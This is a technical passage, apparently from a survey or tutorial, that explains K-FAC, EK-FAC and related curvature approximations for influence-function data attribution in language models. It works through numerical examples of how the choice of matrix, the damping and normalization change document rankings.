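Raising one weight and lowering the other had zero curvature, because the two changes cancel in the output. The approximation gives every direction a curvature of 1, so it no longer captures how one layer can compensate for another.

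Martens and Grosse examined the cross-layer blocks of their approximate Fisher on a small digit classifier whose middle layers had 20 units each. These blocks were substantial, but the inverse of the matrix was concentrated in blocks for the same layer or neighboring layers. Influence functions use the inverse, so dropping the cross-layer blocks does less damage than you would expect from their size in the Fisher.

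Martens and Grosse explain the pattern through regression. The entry for two variables in an inverse covariance matrix is small if one adds little to a prediction of the other once all the remaining variables are known. The most useful predictors of one entry of a layer's gradient are usually the other entries from that layer, followed by those from the layers directly above and below. Martens and Grosse also built a version that keeps the links between neighboring layers. It matched the inverse considerably better but takes more computation. Attribution work on language models has used the simpler version.

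It is unclear how well this evidence carries over to transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models. The argument assumes that information reaches a layer only through its neighbors, but transformers have residual connections that carry each layer's output directly to all later ones. Hong and colleagues cite more encouraging theoretical results. Under cross-entropy loss, training tends to push the links between blocks toward zero, and at random initialization the links also shrink relative to the diagonal blocks as the number of classes grows. Language models have very many classes, but these results only cover networks with at most one hidden layer.

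Separating the layers makes the influence score a sum with one term per layer, so an investigator can see which layers contribute most to it.

### Two small matrices per layer

A single layer's block is still enormous. A layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs has $MP$ weights, and its block has $M^2P^2$ entries. K-FAC replaces the block with a Kronecker product. The Kronecker product $A \otimes S$ multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$ and puts the results in a grid:

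$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&0\\0&8&0&4\\1&0&1&0\\0&4&0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two 2-by-2 matrices thus describe a 4-by-4 matrix. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two small inverses:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1&0\\0&0.25&0&-0.25\\-1&0&2&0\\0&-0.25&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

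The structure suits neural networks because of the form a layer's gradient takes. Let $a$ be the vector of inputs to the layer and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, computed with a label drawn from the model. The gradient for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is then $a_i\delta_j$. The block's entry for this weight and another one, from input $k$ to output $l$, is the average of $a_i a_k\,\delta_j\delta_l$. K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of two averages:

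$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_k\,\delta_j\delta_l] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[a_i a_k]\;\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\delta_l].$$

The whole block becomes $A\otimes S$, with $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $S=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$. This would be exact if a layer's inputs were statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. Martens and Grosse call it a major approximation and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. It would also be exact if the inputs and gradients were jointly Gaussian, but they know of no reason to expect this. In their small digit classifier, the approximation still captured the coarse structure of the Fisher.

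Hong and colleagues point out that K-FAC can't represent input patterns that produce both high activations and large error signals. An invented layer with two inputs and two outputs shows why this matters for attribution. Suppose 10% of the training examples are code, with inputs (2, 0) and output gradients of (5, 0) or (−5, 0). The other 90% are prose, with inputs (0, 1) and output gradients of (0, 1) or (0, −1). Then the diagonal entries are 0.4 and 0.9 for $A$ and 2.5 and 0.9 for $S$, and all off-diagonal entries are zero.

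| Weight | Exact curvature | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 (used by code) | 10 | 1 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Input 2 to output 2 (used by prose) | 0.9 | 0.81 |

K-FAC underestimates the curvature for code tenfold, because $A$ and $S$ are averaged separately, which loses the information that the large inputs and the large gradients come from the same examples. If a query's gradient is 1 for each of the two weights in use, a code document with gradient 10 should score 10/10 = 1, slightly less than a prose document with gradient 1, which should score 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1. With K-FAC and no damping, the code document scores 10 and the prose document 1.2. In this case, K-FAC would greatly overstate the influence of rare, unusual documents, which are often what an investigator is looking for.

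### What the approximation saves

With K-FAC, if a layer's gradient is written as a matrix $V$ with $P$ rows and $M$ columns, its product with the inverse block is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$, which can be computed without forming the large inverse block.

A feed-forward layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs is typical of a language model with about seven billion parameters. The counts below are for a layer of this size, excluding biases.

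| Object | Numbers to store | Relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's weights | 67.1 million | 1 |
| Exact Gauss-Newton block | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 67.1 million |
| $A$ | 16.8 million | 0.25 |
| $S$ | 268.4 million | 4 |
| $A$ and $S$ together | 285.2 million | 4.25 |

At four bytes per number, the exact block would take up 18 petabytes, while $A$ and $S$ need 1.1 gigabytes. Inverting a matrix takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the cube of its width, which comes to about $3\times10^{23}$ for the exact block and $4.5\times10^{12}$ for $A$ and $S$ together. An optimizer has to repeat this work as the network changes during training, but attribution uses a finished model, so an investigator can do the inversion once and then trace any number of queries. Grosse and colleagues therefore consider the computation it requires inconsequential.

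Grosse and Martens (2016), in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, note that damping, which adds a multiple of the identity, breaks the Kronecker structure, so the inverse can no longer be computed by inverting $A$ and $S$ separately. It can instead be computed from their eigenvectors and eigenvalues. If $A$ has eigenvalues $\alpha_i$ and $S$ has eigenvalues $\sigma_j$, each pair of their eigenvectors combines into an eigenvector of $A\otimes S$ with eigenvalue $\alpha_i\sigma_j$. Damping changes this eigenvalue to $\alpha_i\sigma_j+\lambda$ but does not change the eigenvectors.

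### Measuring the eigenvalues again

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, noticed that K-FAC's eigenvalues are more restricted than they need to be. The layer above has 67.1 million combined eigenvectors, but K-FAC derives all their eigenvalues from just 20,480 numbers, the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$. Storing a separate value for each combined eigenvector takes no more space than the layer's weights. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, works like this:

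1. Run a sample of training text through the model, draw labels from the model's predictions, and average $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ for each layer to get $A$ and $S$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of both matrices and put them in the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$.
3. Make a second pass over the text. For each gradient grid $V$, again with labels drawn from the model, compute $Q_S^\top V Q_A$, which expresses the gradient in terms of the combined eigenvectors. Square every entry and average over the sample. The result is a grid of variances $\mu_{ij}$, and these are the corrected eigenvalues.
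4. Add the damping $\lambda$ to each.
5. To apply the inverse to a query gradient, rotate it in the same way, divide each entry by $\mu_{ij}+\lambda$, and rotate it back.

The formula from step 5 is

$$Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^\top V Q_A}{\mu+\lambda}\right]Q_A^\top,$$

with the division taken entry by entry. EK-FAC stores $Q_A$, $Q_S$ and $\mu$, or 352 million numbers for the example layer, 5.25 times as many as the weights. In general the ratio is $M/P+P/M+1$. It is lowest, at 3, for a square layer, and grows as the layer's two sides become more unequal.

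In the invented layer with code and prose, the second pass measures 10, 0, 0 and 0.9, which exactly match the true curvature. This correction recovers the information missing from $A$ and $S$ because it uses whole gradients instead of averaging inputs and output gradients separately.

George and colleagues proved that, with the eigenvectors fixed, no other eigenvalues bring the matrix closer to $G$. They measured closeness by the sum of squared errors across entries, which doesn't change when both matrices are rotated into the basis of combined eigenvectors. The approximation is diagonal in that basis, so the eigenvalues affect only the diagonal errors, and step 3 makes those zero. K-FAC uses the same eigenvectors, so EK-FAC is at least as close to each layer's block as K-FAC is.

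But they add that a better approximation of the matrix doesn't guarantee a better approximation of its inverse. Replacing an eigenvalue of 10 with 9 changes the matrix by 1 and the inverse by about 0.01. Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 changes the matrix by 0.09 and the inverse by 90. The first error is larger by the measure used in the proof, but the second would do far more harm to an undamped influence score.

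Experiments that trained networks with K-FAC and EK-FAC are only indirect evidence for attribution. EK-FAC often made faster progress, partly because it can update the eigenvalues with little computation while the network changes. Attribution uses a finished model, which doesn't change, so this advantage disappears. Retraining experiments on small networks provide more direct evidence, and they trace most of K-FAC's error to its eigenvalues.

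EK-FAC does not correct the eigenvectors. Written as a grid, each combined eigenvector is the product of one pattern of outputs and one pattern of inputs. The true block can have eigenvectors that no such product matches. Suppose the gradients for two weights, from input 1 to output 1 and from input 2 to output 2, are always equal and have variance 1. The true eigenvector changes both weights together and has eigenvalue 2, while changing them in opposite directions has eigenvalue 0. As a grid, the joint change is

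$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which needs two patterns of inputs and two of outputs. If EK-FAC's eigenvectors are the individual weights, it assigns each an eigenvalue of 1 and misses the link between them. It also leaves the links between layers at zero.

### Fitting the factors to a language model

A language model applies the same weights at every token, which complicates K-FAC. The gradient for a document is the sum of the gradients at its tokens, and their contribution to curvature would grow in proportion to the number of tokens $T$ if they were independent, or to $T^2$ if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues suggest that real text lies between these extremes, and that where it lies depends on the direction in parameter space. Gradients related to grammatical roles may be nearly independent from one token to the next, while those related to a document's topic may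 persist throughout. They fit $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, but measure the eigenvalues using whole-document gradients. The eigenvalues therefore reflect the correlation between tokens, which is a further reason to prefer EK-FAC to K-FAC for text.

Large models require more shortcuts. Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only for the feed-forward layers and treated attention, embeddings and normalization as fixed. Feed-forward layers contain most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there, but Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the rest probably misses some influence. Sindlinger and colleagues, working with smaller models, included every linear layer except the one that produces the final logits, and left out the token embeddings.

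*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares applying EK-FAC to all layers with applying it only to the feed-forward layers, using a small language model trained on English text from the Penn Treebank. The score for estimation quality was 0.612 with all layers and 0.523 with only the feed-forward layers. Leaving out attention cut the time to score 500 candidate documents from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds but barely changed the time to fit the factors. The paper presents this as support for using feed-forward layers alone in large models. That may be reasonable where memory is the limit, but the loss of accuracy isn't small, and it could be larger for a behavior that depends heavily on attention.

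The factors are also estimated from a sample of the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) fits EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using 100,000 pretraining documents, then scores 5 million. This sample has many more token positions than the 16,384 needed for $S$ to have full rank in the example layer. But a kind of document that makes up one in 100,000 would appear about once, so the estimated curvature along any directions specific to such documents would be very uncertain.

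Even EK-FAC requires a lot of storage at this scale. Ruis and colleagues estimated that it would take about 70 billion numbers for the smaller model and 320 billion for the larger one, roughly ten times the parameter count. To reduce the computation needed for the eigenvectors, they followed Grosse and colleagues in dividing $A$ and $S$ into blocks and setting everything outside the blocks to zero, with two blocks for the smaller model and four for the larger. In the example layer, two blocks would reduce EK-FAC's storage from 352 million to 210 million numbers, but would ignore correlations between the two halves of the layer's inputs and between the two halves of its outputs.

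For a fine-tuned model, an investigator may be able to ignore most of the parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices, called an adapter, added to each chosen layer. When a model has adapters, the Bergson library from Quirke and colleagues collects gradients for the adapters alone. For the example layer, an adapter of rank 32 has 655,360 parameters, about 1% of the original number. Because fine-tuning doesn't change the frozen weights, ignoring them loses nothing if the unwanted behavior came from the fine-tuning data.

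LoRA does less to shrink K-FAC. One thin matrix still has 4,096 inputs and the other still has 16,384 outputs, so the factors still contain 285 million numbers. The model also multiplies the two matrices together, so a change in one can offset a change in the other, as in the two-weight network. K-FAC leaves out this interaction because it treats the matrices as separate layers.

### Three ways to apply the factors

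Once the factors have been computed, the training gradients become the main bottleneck. Computing them for every document in a pretraining corpus takes about as much work as pretraining, and each gradient is as large as the part of the model being studied. Storing them all is infeasible, since the gradients of 5 million sentences would fill 1.3 petabytes for the example layer alone.

Grosse and colleagues tried narrowing the candidates with a keyword search, keeping the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. But such a filter excludes documents that influence the model through an abstract similarity, which may be how a disposition spreads from narrow data. Sindlinger and colleagues describe three alternatives that keep all the candidates and use less computation to compare each one.

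Grosse and colleagues developed query batching to handle many queries in one pass over the training data. The method first applies the full damped inverse to each query gradient and holds the results in memory. It then computes each training gradient once, takes its dot product with every stored result, and discards it. To fit many queries in memory, the method approximates each query's grid as a sum of a few products, each of one column and one row. With 32 such products, the example layer needs 655,360 numbers per query instead of 67.1 million.

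This compression works because a gradient grid is a sum of one product per token, and most queries are short. Dividing by the damped eigenvalues can destroy that structure, but Grosse and colleagues found that keeping only 32 products caused negligible error in a model with 52 billion parameters. Ruis and colleagues used the same approach to score 5 million documents against 100 queries in one pass. Queries added later require another pass over the documents, which is inconvenient for someone who keeps revising the prompts meant to capture a disposition.

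The sketched scheme instead stores a compressed version of every training gradient. Like TrackStar, it splits the inverse into two square roots, one for each gradient. The method divides each rotated training gradient by $\sqrt{\mu_{ij}+\lambda}$ and rotates it back. It then multiplies the grid on both sides by matrices of random +1s and −1s:

$$\Phi_S\left(\text{adjusted gradient}\right)\Phi_A^\top.$$

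This random projection approximately preserves dot products, up to a constant factor. If $\Phi_S$ and $\Phi_A$ have 32 rows each, 1,024 numbers replace the 67.1 million for the example layer, and the compressed gradients of the 5 million sentences fit into 20 gigabytes. New queries then require only small dot products. However, the full gradient still has to be rotated before compression, which takes about 1.4 trillion multiplications per document for this layer.

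The fused scheme avoids that step. Without damping, K-FAC's inverse square root is $A^{-1/2}\otimes S^{-1/2}$, so the compressed gradient is

$$\left(\Phi_S S^{-1/2}\right)V\left(A^{-1/2}\Phi_A^\top\right).$$

The two matrices in parentheses are small and don't depend on the document, so the investigator computes them once. Each gradient then takes about 2 billion multiplications for the example layer, several hundred times fewer than the rotation requires.

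The fused scheme can't use the eigenvalue correction because it has to scale the left and right sides separately. This works for K-FAC because each eigenvalue is a product $\alpha_i\sigma_j$, so the scheme can divide one side by $\sqrt{\sigma_j}$ and the other by $\sqrt{\alpha_i}$. In a 2-by-2 grid of such products, the entries on each diagonal always multiply to the same number. This holds for K-FAC's values for code and prose, since 1 × 0.81 = 0.36 × 2.25, but not for the corrected values, since 10 × 0.9 ≠ 0 × 0. No pair of left and right scalings can reproduce the corrected values, so EK-FAC has to rotate the full gradient before dividing.

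Ordinary damping also fails, because $\alpha_i\sigma_j+\lambda$ is not a product either. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore damp the two factors separately, adding to each $\lambda$ times its average eigenvalue, so the combined eigenvalue becomes $(\alpha_i+\lambda\bar\alpha)(\sigma_j+\lambda\bar\sigma)$. This adds more damping where either factor is large, whereas ordinary damping adds the same amount everywhere. A damping of 0.1 therefore has a different effect in the fused scheme than in the other two.

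Sindlinger and colleagues used the fused scheme for their main results, so those results are evidence about K-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. They also compared the schemes and found that query batching agreed least with the others.

Researchers can also combine these shortcuts in other ways. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a damped Gauss-Newton matrix with EK-FAC and low-rank gradient projection, and its experiments include a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

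### Using EK-FAC as a starting point

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, point out that there is no simple way to make EK-FAC more accurate by using more compute. A larger sample improves the estimates of the factors but doesn't remove the assumptions behind them. Iterative solvers approach the exact damped Gauss-Newton solution, but slowly.

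Their method, ASTRA, combines the two. It looks for the vector $x$ that solves $(G+\lambda I)x=\nabla f$, where $\nabla f$ is the query gradient. Starting from zero, it repeats

$$x \leftarrow x-\eta\,(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\left[(G+\lambda I)x-\nabla f\right].$$

Here $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC matrix and $\eta$ is a step size. The expression in square brackets measures how far $x$ is from solving the equation. Computing it requires only products of $G$ with a vector, which the method estimates from small batches without storing $G$. EK-FAC then turns this error into a well-scaled step.

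With $\eta=1$, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct it using the actual Gauss-Newton matrix, including the links between layers and the directions that EK-FAC gets wrong. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the method took hundreds of iterations rather than thousands. Each query needs its own run, so the method is better suited to one query gradient that combines many examples of a behavior than to hundreds of separate prompts.

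## When a different matrix changes the ranking

An investigator rarely needs the exact size of an influence score. What matters is the order, because the documents at the top are the ones that people read, blame or delete. A poor approximation of the curvature can leave that order intact, and a fairly good one can still put the wrong document first. The eigenvector form of the score, with damping included, shows when each happens:

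$$\text{score} = \sum_i \frac{q_i\, g_i}{\mu_i + \lambda}.$$

As before, $q_i$ and $g_i$ are the components of the query gradient and the training gradient along the matrix's $i$-th eigenvector, $\mu_i$ is the eigenvalue, and $\lambda$ is the damping.

Suppose training example A has a gradient only along direction 1 and example B only along direction 2, and both have a positive dot product with the query. Then A ranks above B if

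$$\frac{q_1\, g^A_1}{q_2\, g^B_2} \;>\; \frac{\mu_1+\lambda}{\mu_2+\lambda}.$$

The left side is the ratio of the two dot products, and the right side is the ratio of the damped curvatures. Two matrices with the same eigenvectors produce different rankings of A and B only if the ratio of dot products lies between their curvature ratios.

In several situations, therefore, a ranking stays the same when the matrix changes. If the gradients overlap with the query only in directions of similar curvature, the right side is close to 1 for every pair, and the plain dot product gives the same order. Heavy damping has the same effect. If $\lambda$ is ten times the largest eigenvalue, the ratio of damped curvatures can't exceed 1.1.

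Multiplying the matrix by a constant $c$ also leaves the order unchanged if there is no damping. With damping, $c\mu_i+\lambda = c(\mu_i+\lambda/c)$, so the new matrix ranks examples as the old one would with damping $\lambda/c$. If the empirical Fisher equals one hundredth of the Gauss-Newton matrix, for example, using it with damping of 0.01 gives the same ranking as using Gauss-Newton with damping of 1.

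Real gradients have components in many directions, and the terms of the sum can cancel. If an example's two terms are 5 and −4.8, its dot product is 0.2. Dividing the terms by curvatures of 1 and 0.9 gives 5 − 5.33 = −0.33, so a 10% difference in curvature is enough to change the sign.

### A reversal that K-FAC misses

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. In each training example, one input is 1 and one output has a gradient of 1 or −1, while the other input and the other output's gradient are 0, so only one weight has a nonzero gradient. A weight's curvature is its average squared gradient, which here equals the share of examples in which its gradient is nonzero: 0.5 for the weight from input 1 to output 1 (pairing 11), 0.1 for pairing 12, 0.1 for pairing 21 and 0.3 for pairing 22.

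K-FAC records how often each input and each output occurs, but not that input 1 usually occurs together with output 1. Input 1 is active in 60% of the examples and output 1 has a gradient in 60%, so K-FAC gives the four pairings curvatures of 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. EK-FAC measures these four eigenvalues again and gets them exactly right.

Let the query gradient be (3, 1, 0, 0), and compare document A, with gradient (2, 0, 0, 0), to document B, with gradient (0, 2, 0, 0). (These gradients use the observed labels, so they can be larger than the ones behind the matrix, which use labels drawn from the model.)

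| Matrix | Curvature for A's weight | Curvature for B's weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (gradient similarity) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| K-FAC | 0.36 | 0.24 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| EK-FAC (exact here) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 | 20 |

The ratio of dot products is 3. The curvature ratio is 1 for the identity, 1.5 for K-FAC and 5 for the exact matrix. K-FAC moves the scores in the right direction, but not far enough to change the order, so an investigator using K-FAC would still attribute the behavior to the same document as one using no curvature.

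Damping can undo the correction. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact matrix gives both documents a score of 10, and at any larger $\lambda$, A ranks first again. This threshold is less than half the average eigenvalue of 0.25.

B should score higher because few other examples constrain its weight, while half the dataset constrains A's. But the score only describes the effect of removing one document at a time. Among 1,000 ordinary training examples with gradients of size 1, each of the 500 in pairing 11 scores 6 and each of the 100 in pairing 12 scores 10, ignoring signs, so the group totals are 3,000 and 1,000. So if a model picked up a disposition from thousands of similar documents, a ranking of individual documents could put rarer ones first, even though the common kind matters more as a group.

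### A reversal that the empirical Fisher causes

The next example is a logistic regression with two parameters. Ten training examples have input (1, 0) and label 1, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.99. Ten others have input (0, 1). Nine of these have label 1 and one has label 0, and the model gives label 1 a probability of 0.9. The query is the log-odds of label 1 for the input (1, 1), so its gradient is (1, 1).

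The Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian here. The scores in the table use curvature summed over the examples rather than averaged, which restores the factor $1/n$. Each score is then the absolute value of the predicted change in the log-odds.

| | One of the ten examples in direction 1 | The odd example in direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of its loss gradient | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Gauss-Newton curvature | 10 × 0.0099 = 0.099 | 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 |
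| Empirical Fisher curvature | 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 | 9 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.9 |
| Score with Gauss-Newton | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Score with the empirical Fisher | 10 | 1.0 |

The two matrices agree in direction 2, where the labels match the model's probabilities, but the empirical Fisher is about a hundred times too small in direction 1. With the empirical Fisher, the odd example falls from first place to eleventh, behind ten interchangeable examples that the model has learned well.

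Retraining gives the same ranking as Gauss-Newton. Training starts with both parameters at zero and follows the gradient in tiny steps until the probability in direction 1 reaches 0.99, by which time the probability in direction 2 has settled at 0.9. Retraining for the same length of time without one of the direction-1 examples lowers the query's log-odds by 0.11, while leaving out the odd example raises them by 2.3. Gauss-Newton underestimates the second effect, and the empirical Fisher overestimates the first about ninetyfold.

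Damping corrects the ranking here, whereas in the K-FAC example it made a correct ranking wrong. Adding 0.01 to both summed curvatures changes the empirical Fisher's scores to 0.91 and 0.99, which narrowly puts the odd example first again.

### How sensitive attributions are to damping

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. It varied the settings of several attribution methods on a small digit classifier, a convolutional network trained on two classes of photographs, and GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, and computed each linear datamodeling score (LDS) from 50 retrained models. For influence functions computed with conjugate gradient, an iterative solver, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Some of that gain may come from a more accurate solution rather than a better ranking rule,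 because the solver ran for only ten steps by default and more damping makes the equation easier to solve.

The best damping value depended on the dataset and the model, and for TRAK and LoGra also on how far the method compressed the gradients. Keeping more dimensions made both methods more sensitive to damping, probably because the larger matrix is closer to singular. This sensitivity explains why keeping more dimensions made the attributions worse in the original work on TRAK. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that TRAK did poorly with 8,192 dimensions and little damping, but that the extra dimensions improved the LDS once they tuned the damping.

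They also proved, under assumptions they admit don't always hold, that a little damping is better than none when an influence function uses the empirical Fisher. In their experiments, the LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell. The eigenvector form makes this shape plausible. With very little damping, the flattest directions and any errors in them dominate the sum, while with a lot of damping the curvature has almost no effect.

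Finding the peak normally requires retraining many models. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the trained model. In eigenvector form, it is

$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}, \qquad t_k = \sum_i \frac{q_i^2\,\mu_i}{(\mu_i+\lambda)^k}.$$

This is the average of $1/(\mu_i+\lambda)$ divided by its root mean square, with more weight on directions where the query gradient is large. It equals 1 if every direction that matters to the query has the same damped curvature, in which case curvature can't affect the ranking. It is close to 0 if a few flat directions dominate. The recommended damping is the value that brings the average $\xi$ over a set of queries closest to 0.5.

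In six test settings, this rule generally did much better than no damping and often came close to the best value. Setting the damping to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently. None of the six settings used a language model, though one used a transformer trained on music. In addition, the target was the LDS, so a different damping value could be best for identifying a handful of harmful documents.

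Some damping is unintentional. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, who developed ASTRA, show that stopping a simple iterative solver after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ is roughly equivalent to adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. In the K-FAC example, an undamped solver that uses the exact matrix with steps of 0.1 gives A a score of 11.1 and B a score of 7.9 after 50 steps, but 12.0 and 19.9 after 500. An investigator who stopped after 50 steps would rank A and B in the wrong order without having chosen any damping.

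The same researchers tested whether the flat directions matter. On two small image datasets, they computed scores using only eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a cutoff, varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Restricting the scores to steep directions lowered the LDS substantially, and the LDS kept rising as the solver resolved flatter directions. This is compatible with some damping being helpful, because damping shrinks the contribution of flat directions without removing it.

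### What unit normalization hides and creates

Many methods also divide each score by the length of the training gradient. Otherwise, a document with a very large gradient can rank highly for almost every query. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, use damped EK-FAC to find sentences that teach a language model grammar, and compute

$$\frac{q^\top M^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}},$$

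where $M$ is the damped curvature matrix. TrackStar also divides by the corresponding length of the query gradient, which makes the score a cosine but doesn't change the ranking for a single query.

If the training gradient lies along one eigenvector, this score is $\pm q_i/\sqrt{\mu_i+\lambda}$, which doesn't depend on the gradient's size and depends on the curvature only through its square root. In the K-FAC example, the query components differ by a factor of 3 and the curvature terms now differ by a factor of only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, so A ranks first with all three matrices, and normalization hides their disagreement.

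In the logistic regression, using cosines hides the disagreement because both matrices now give the wrong ranking. Ignoring signs, the examples in direction 1 score 0.95 and the odd one 0.31 with Gauss-Newton, compared with 1.00 and 0.03 with the empirical Fisher. The odd example also ties with its nine correctly labeled neighbors, because only its large gradient had set it apart.

Normalization can also make the rankings from the two matrices differ. If the query in the layer example is changed to (2, 1, 0, 0) and A's gradient to (8, 0, 0, 0), A's large gradient keeps it ahead without normalization, by 16 to 2 with the identity and by 32 to 20 with the exact matrix. With normalization, A still wins by 2 to 1 with the identity, but B wins by 3.2 to 2.8 with the exact matrix.

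On real text, normalization can matter more than the matrix. Chang and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter language model complete 5,415 facts, and searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the ones that state each fact. The table's first measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.1 if it always comes tenth. The second is the average rise in the fact's probability after one training step on each of the top ten retrieved sentences, taken separately.

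| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the fact's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| Normalization only | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Normalization and an empirical Fisher | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| TrackStar, with the query matrix mixed in | 0.365 | 0.90% |

Normalization accounts for most of the improvement in finding the right sentences. The empirical Fisher adds little by that measure, but it increases the effect on the model by two-thirds as much as normalization does. This split may depend on the order in which the steps were added, which can't be checked because the table has no row for the empirical Fisher alone.

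When the search covered the whole pretraining corpus, which has much longer passages, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.003 without normalization and 0.252 with it. Both versions divided each gradient entry by its typical size, so this diagonal correction alone did not stop documents with large gradients from dominating the rankings. The full TrackStar method reached 0.338.

Chang and colleagues were surprised that normalization raised the fact's probability. Normalization ranks documents by their effect on the query relative to their overall effect on the model, and a document with a large overall effect could still have raised the probability more. They conclude that normalization removes noise.

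The correction can be too strong. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for a fact had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). They blame normalization, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short sentence.

Normalization may also discard evidence that an investigator wants, because an unusual gradient can be a reason to suspect a training example, and a normalized score ignores the gradient's size. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) studies self-influence, which is essentially the square of the length that normalization divides by. Ranking a photograph classifier's training images by self-influence placed 94.1% of the images with corrupted labels in the top 20%.

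Because normalized scores depend on the square root of curvature, they should also be less sensitive to damping. That may be one reason Sindlinger and colleagues saw little change when they raised the damping from 0.01 to 0.1. Precision at 10, averaged over four grammatical constructions, rose by 0.7 to 1.4 points, depending on the version of K-FAC or EK-FAC.

### How often real rankings would change

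For a given query, every score is the dot product of a training gradient with the vector $w = (M+\lambda I)^{-1}q$, where $M$ is now the undamped matrix. The choice of matrix therefore affects the ranking only through the direction of $w$, even when the matrices have different eigenvectors. If the differences between training gradients pointed equally often in every direction, the share of training-example pairs whose order changes between two matrices would be the angle between their $w$ vectors divided by 180 degrees. In the layer example, the angle between the K-FAC vector and the exact matrix's vector is 32 degrees, which would reverse 18% of pairs. The angle between the identity's vector and the exact matrix's vector is 41 degrees, which would reverse 23%.

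But some gradient directions are more common than others in the training set. Half of the examples in that layer affect pairing 11, and only a tenth affect pairing 12. With these frequencies, K-FAC's scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the exact scores across the training set, and the identity's scores have a correlation of 0.88, though the wrong kind of example still ranks first under both.

An investigator can't tell from the algebra how often changing the matrix would change the ranking for real gradients. They can measure the angle, or the overlap between two top-ten lists, without retraining. To find out which list is better, they need to retrain or use data whose true sources are known.

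Some evidence suggests that the identity matrix often does well. In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression on 150 points in two dimensions, ten of them with flipped labels. The plain dot product ranked the points in almost the same order as the full influence function. On a small three-layer network with 20 flipped labels among 200 points, the two rankings differed, and the dot product separated the flipped labels better. The first result is probably due in large part to the data, since curvature can't differ much between directions when the two clusters are evenly spread. The second experiment tested whether a method finds wrong labels, which it can do well without predicting the effect of removing an example.

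Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, review further cases in which the identity matrix matches or beats more elaborate ones. Several involve detecting anomalies or unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't require ranking training examples by their effect on a query.

Li, Li and Chen asked whether TRAK's rankings would stay the same if the training data shifted slightly. In their photograph classifier, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that TRAK inverts was more than 100,000 times the smallest. They could not guarantee the order of any pair of examples when they measured shifts by ordinary distance, but they could guarantee 68.7% of pairs when they measured distance with the inverse of that matrix, which counts shifts along directions with small eigenvalues as large. These are worst-case bounds, so a pair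 without a guarantee may still be stable.

For a query about misalignment, the effect of the curvature matrix depends on the direction of the query's gradient. If thousands of examples of bad advice all push the model in that direction, and it hasn't yet fitted them closely, the direction will have high curvature, which lowers each example's score. If the model has fitted them almost perfectly, the direction may be nearly flat, and the score will depend heavily on the damping and on whether the matrix uses observed labels.

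## Small networks retrained thousands of times

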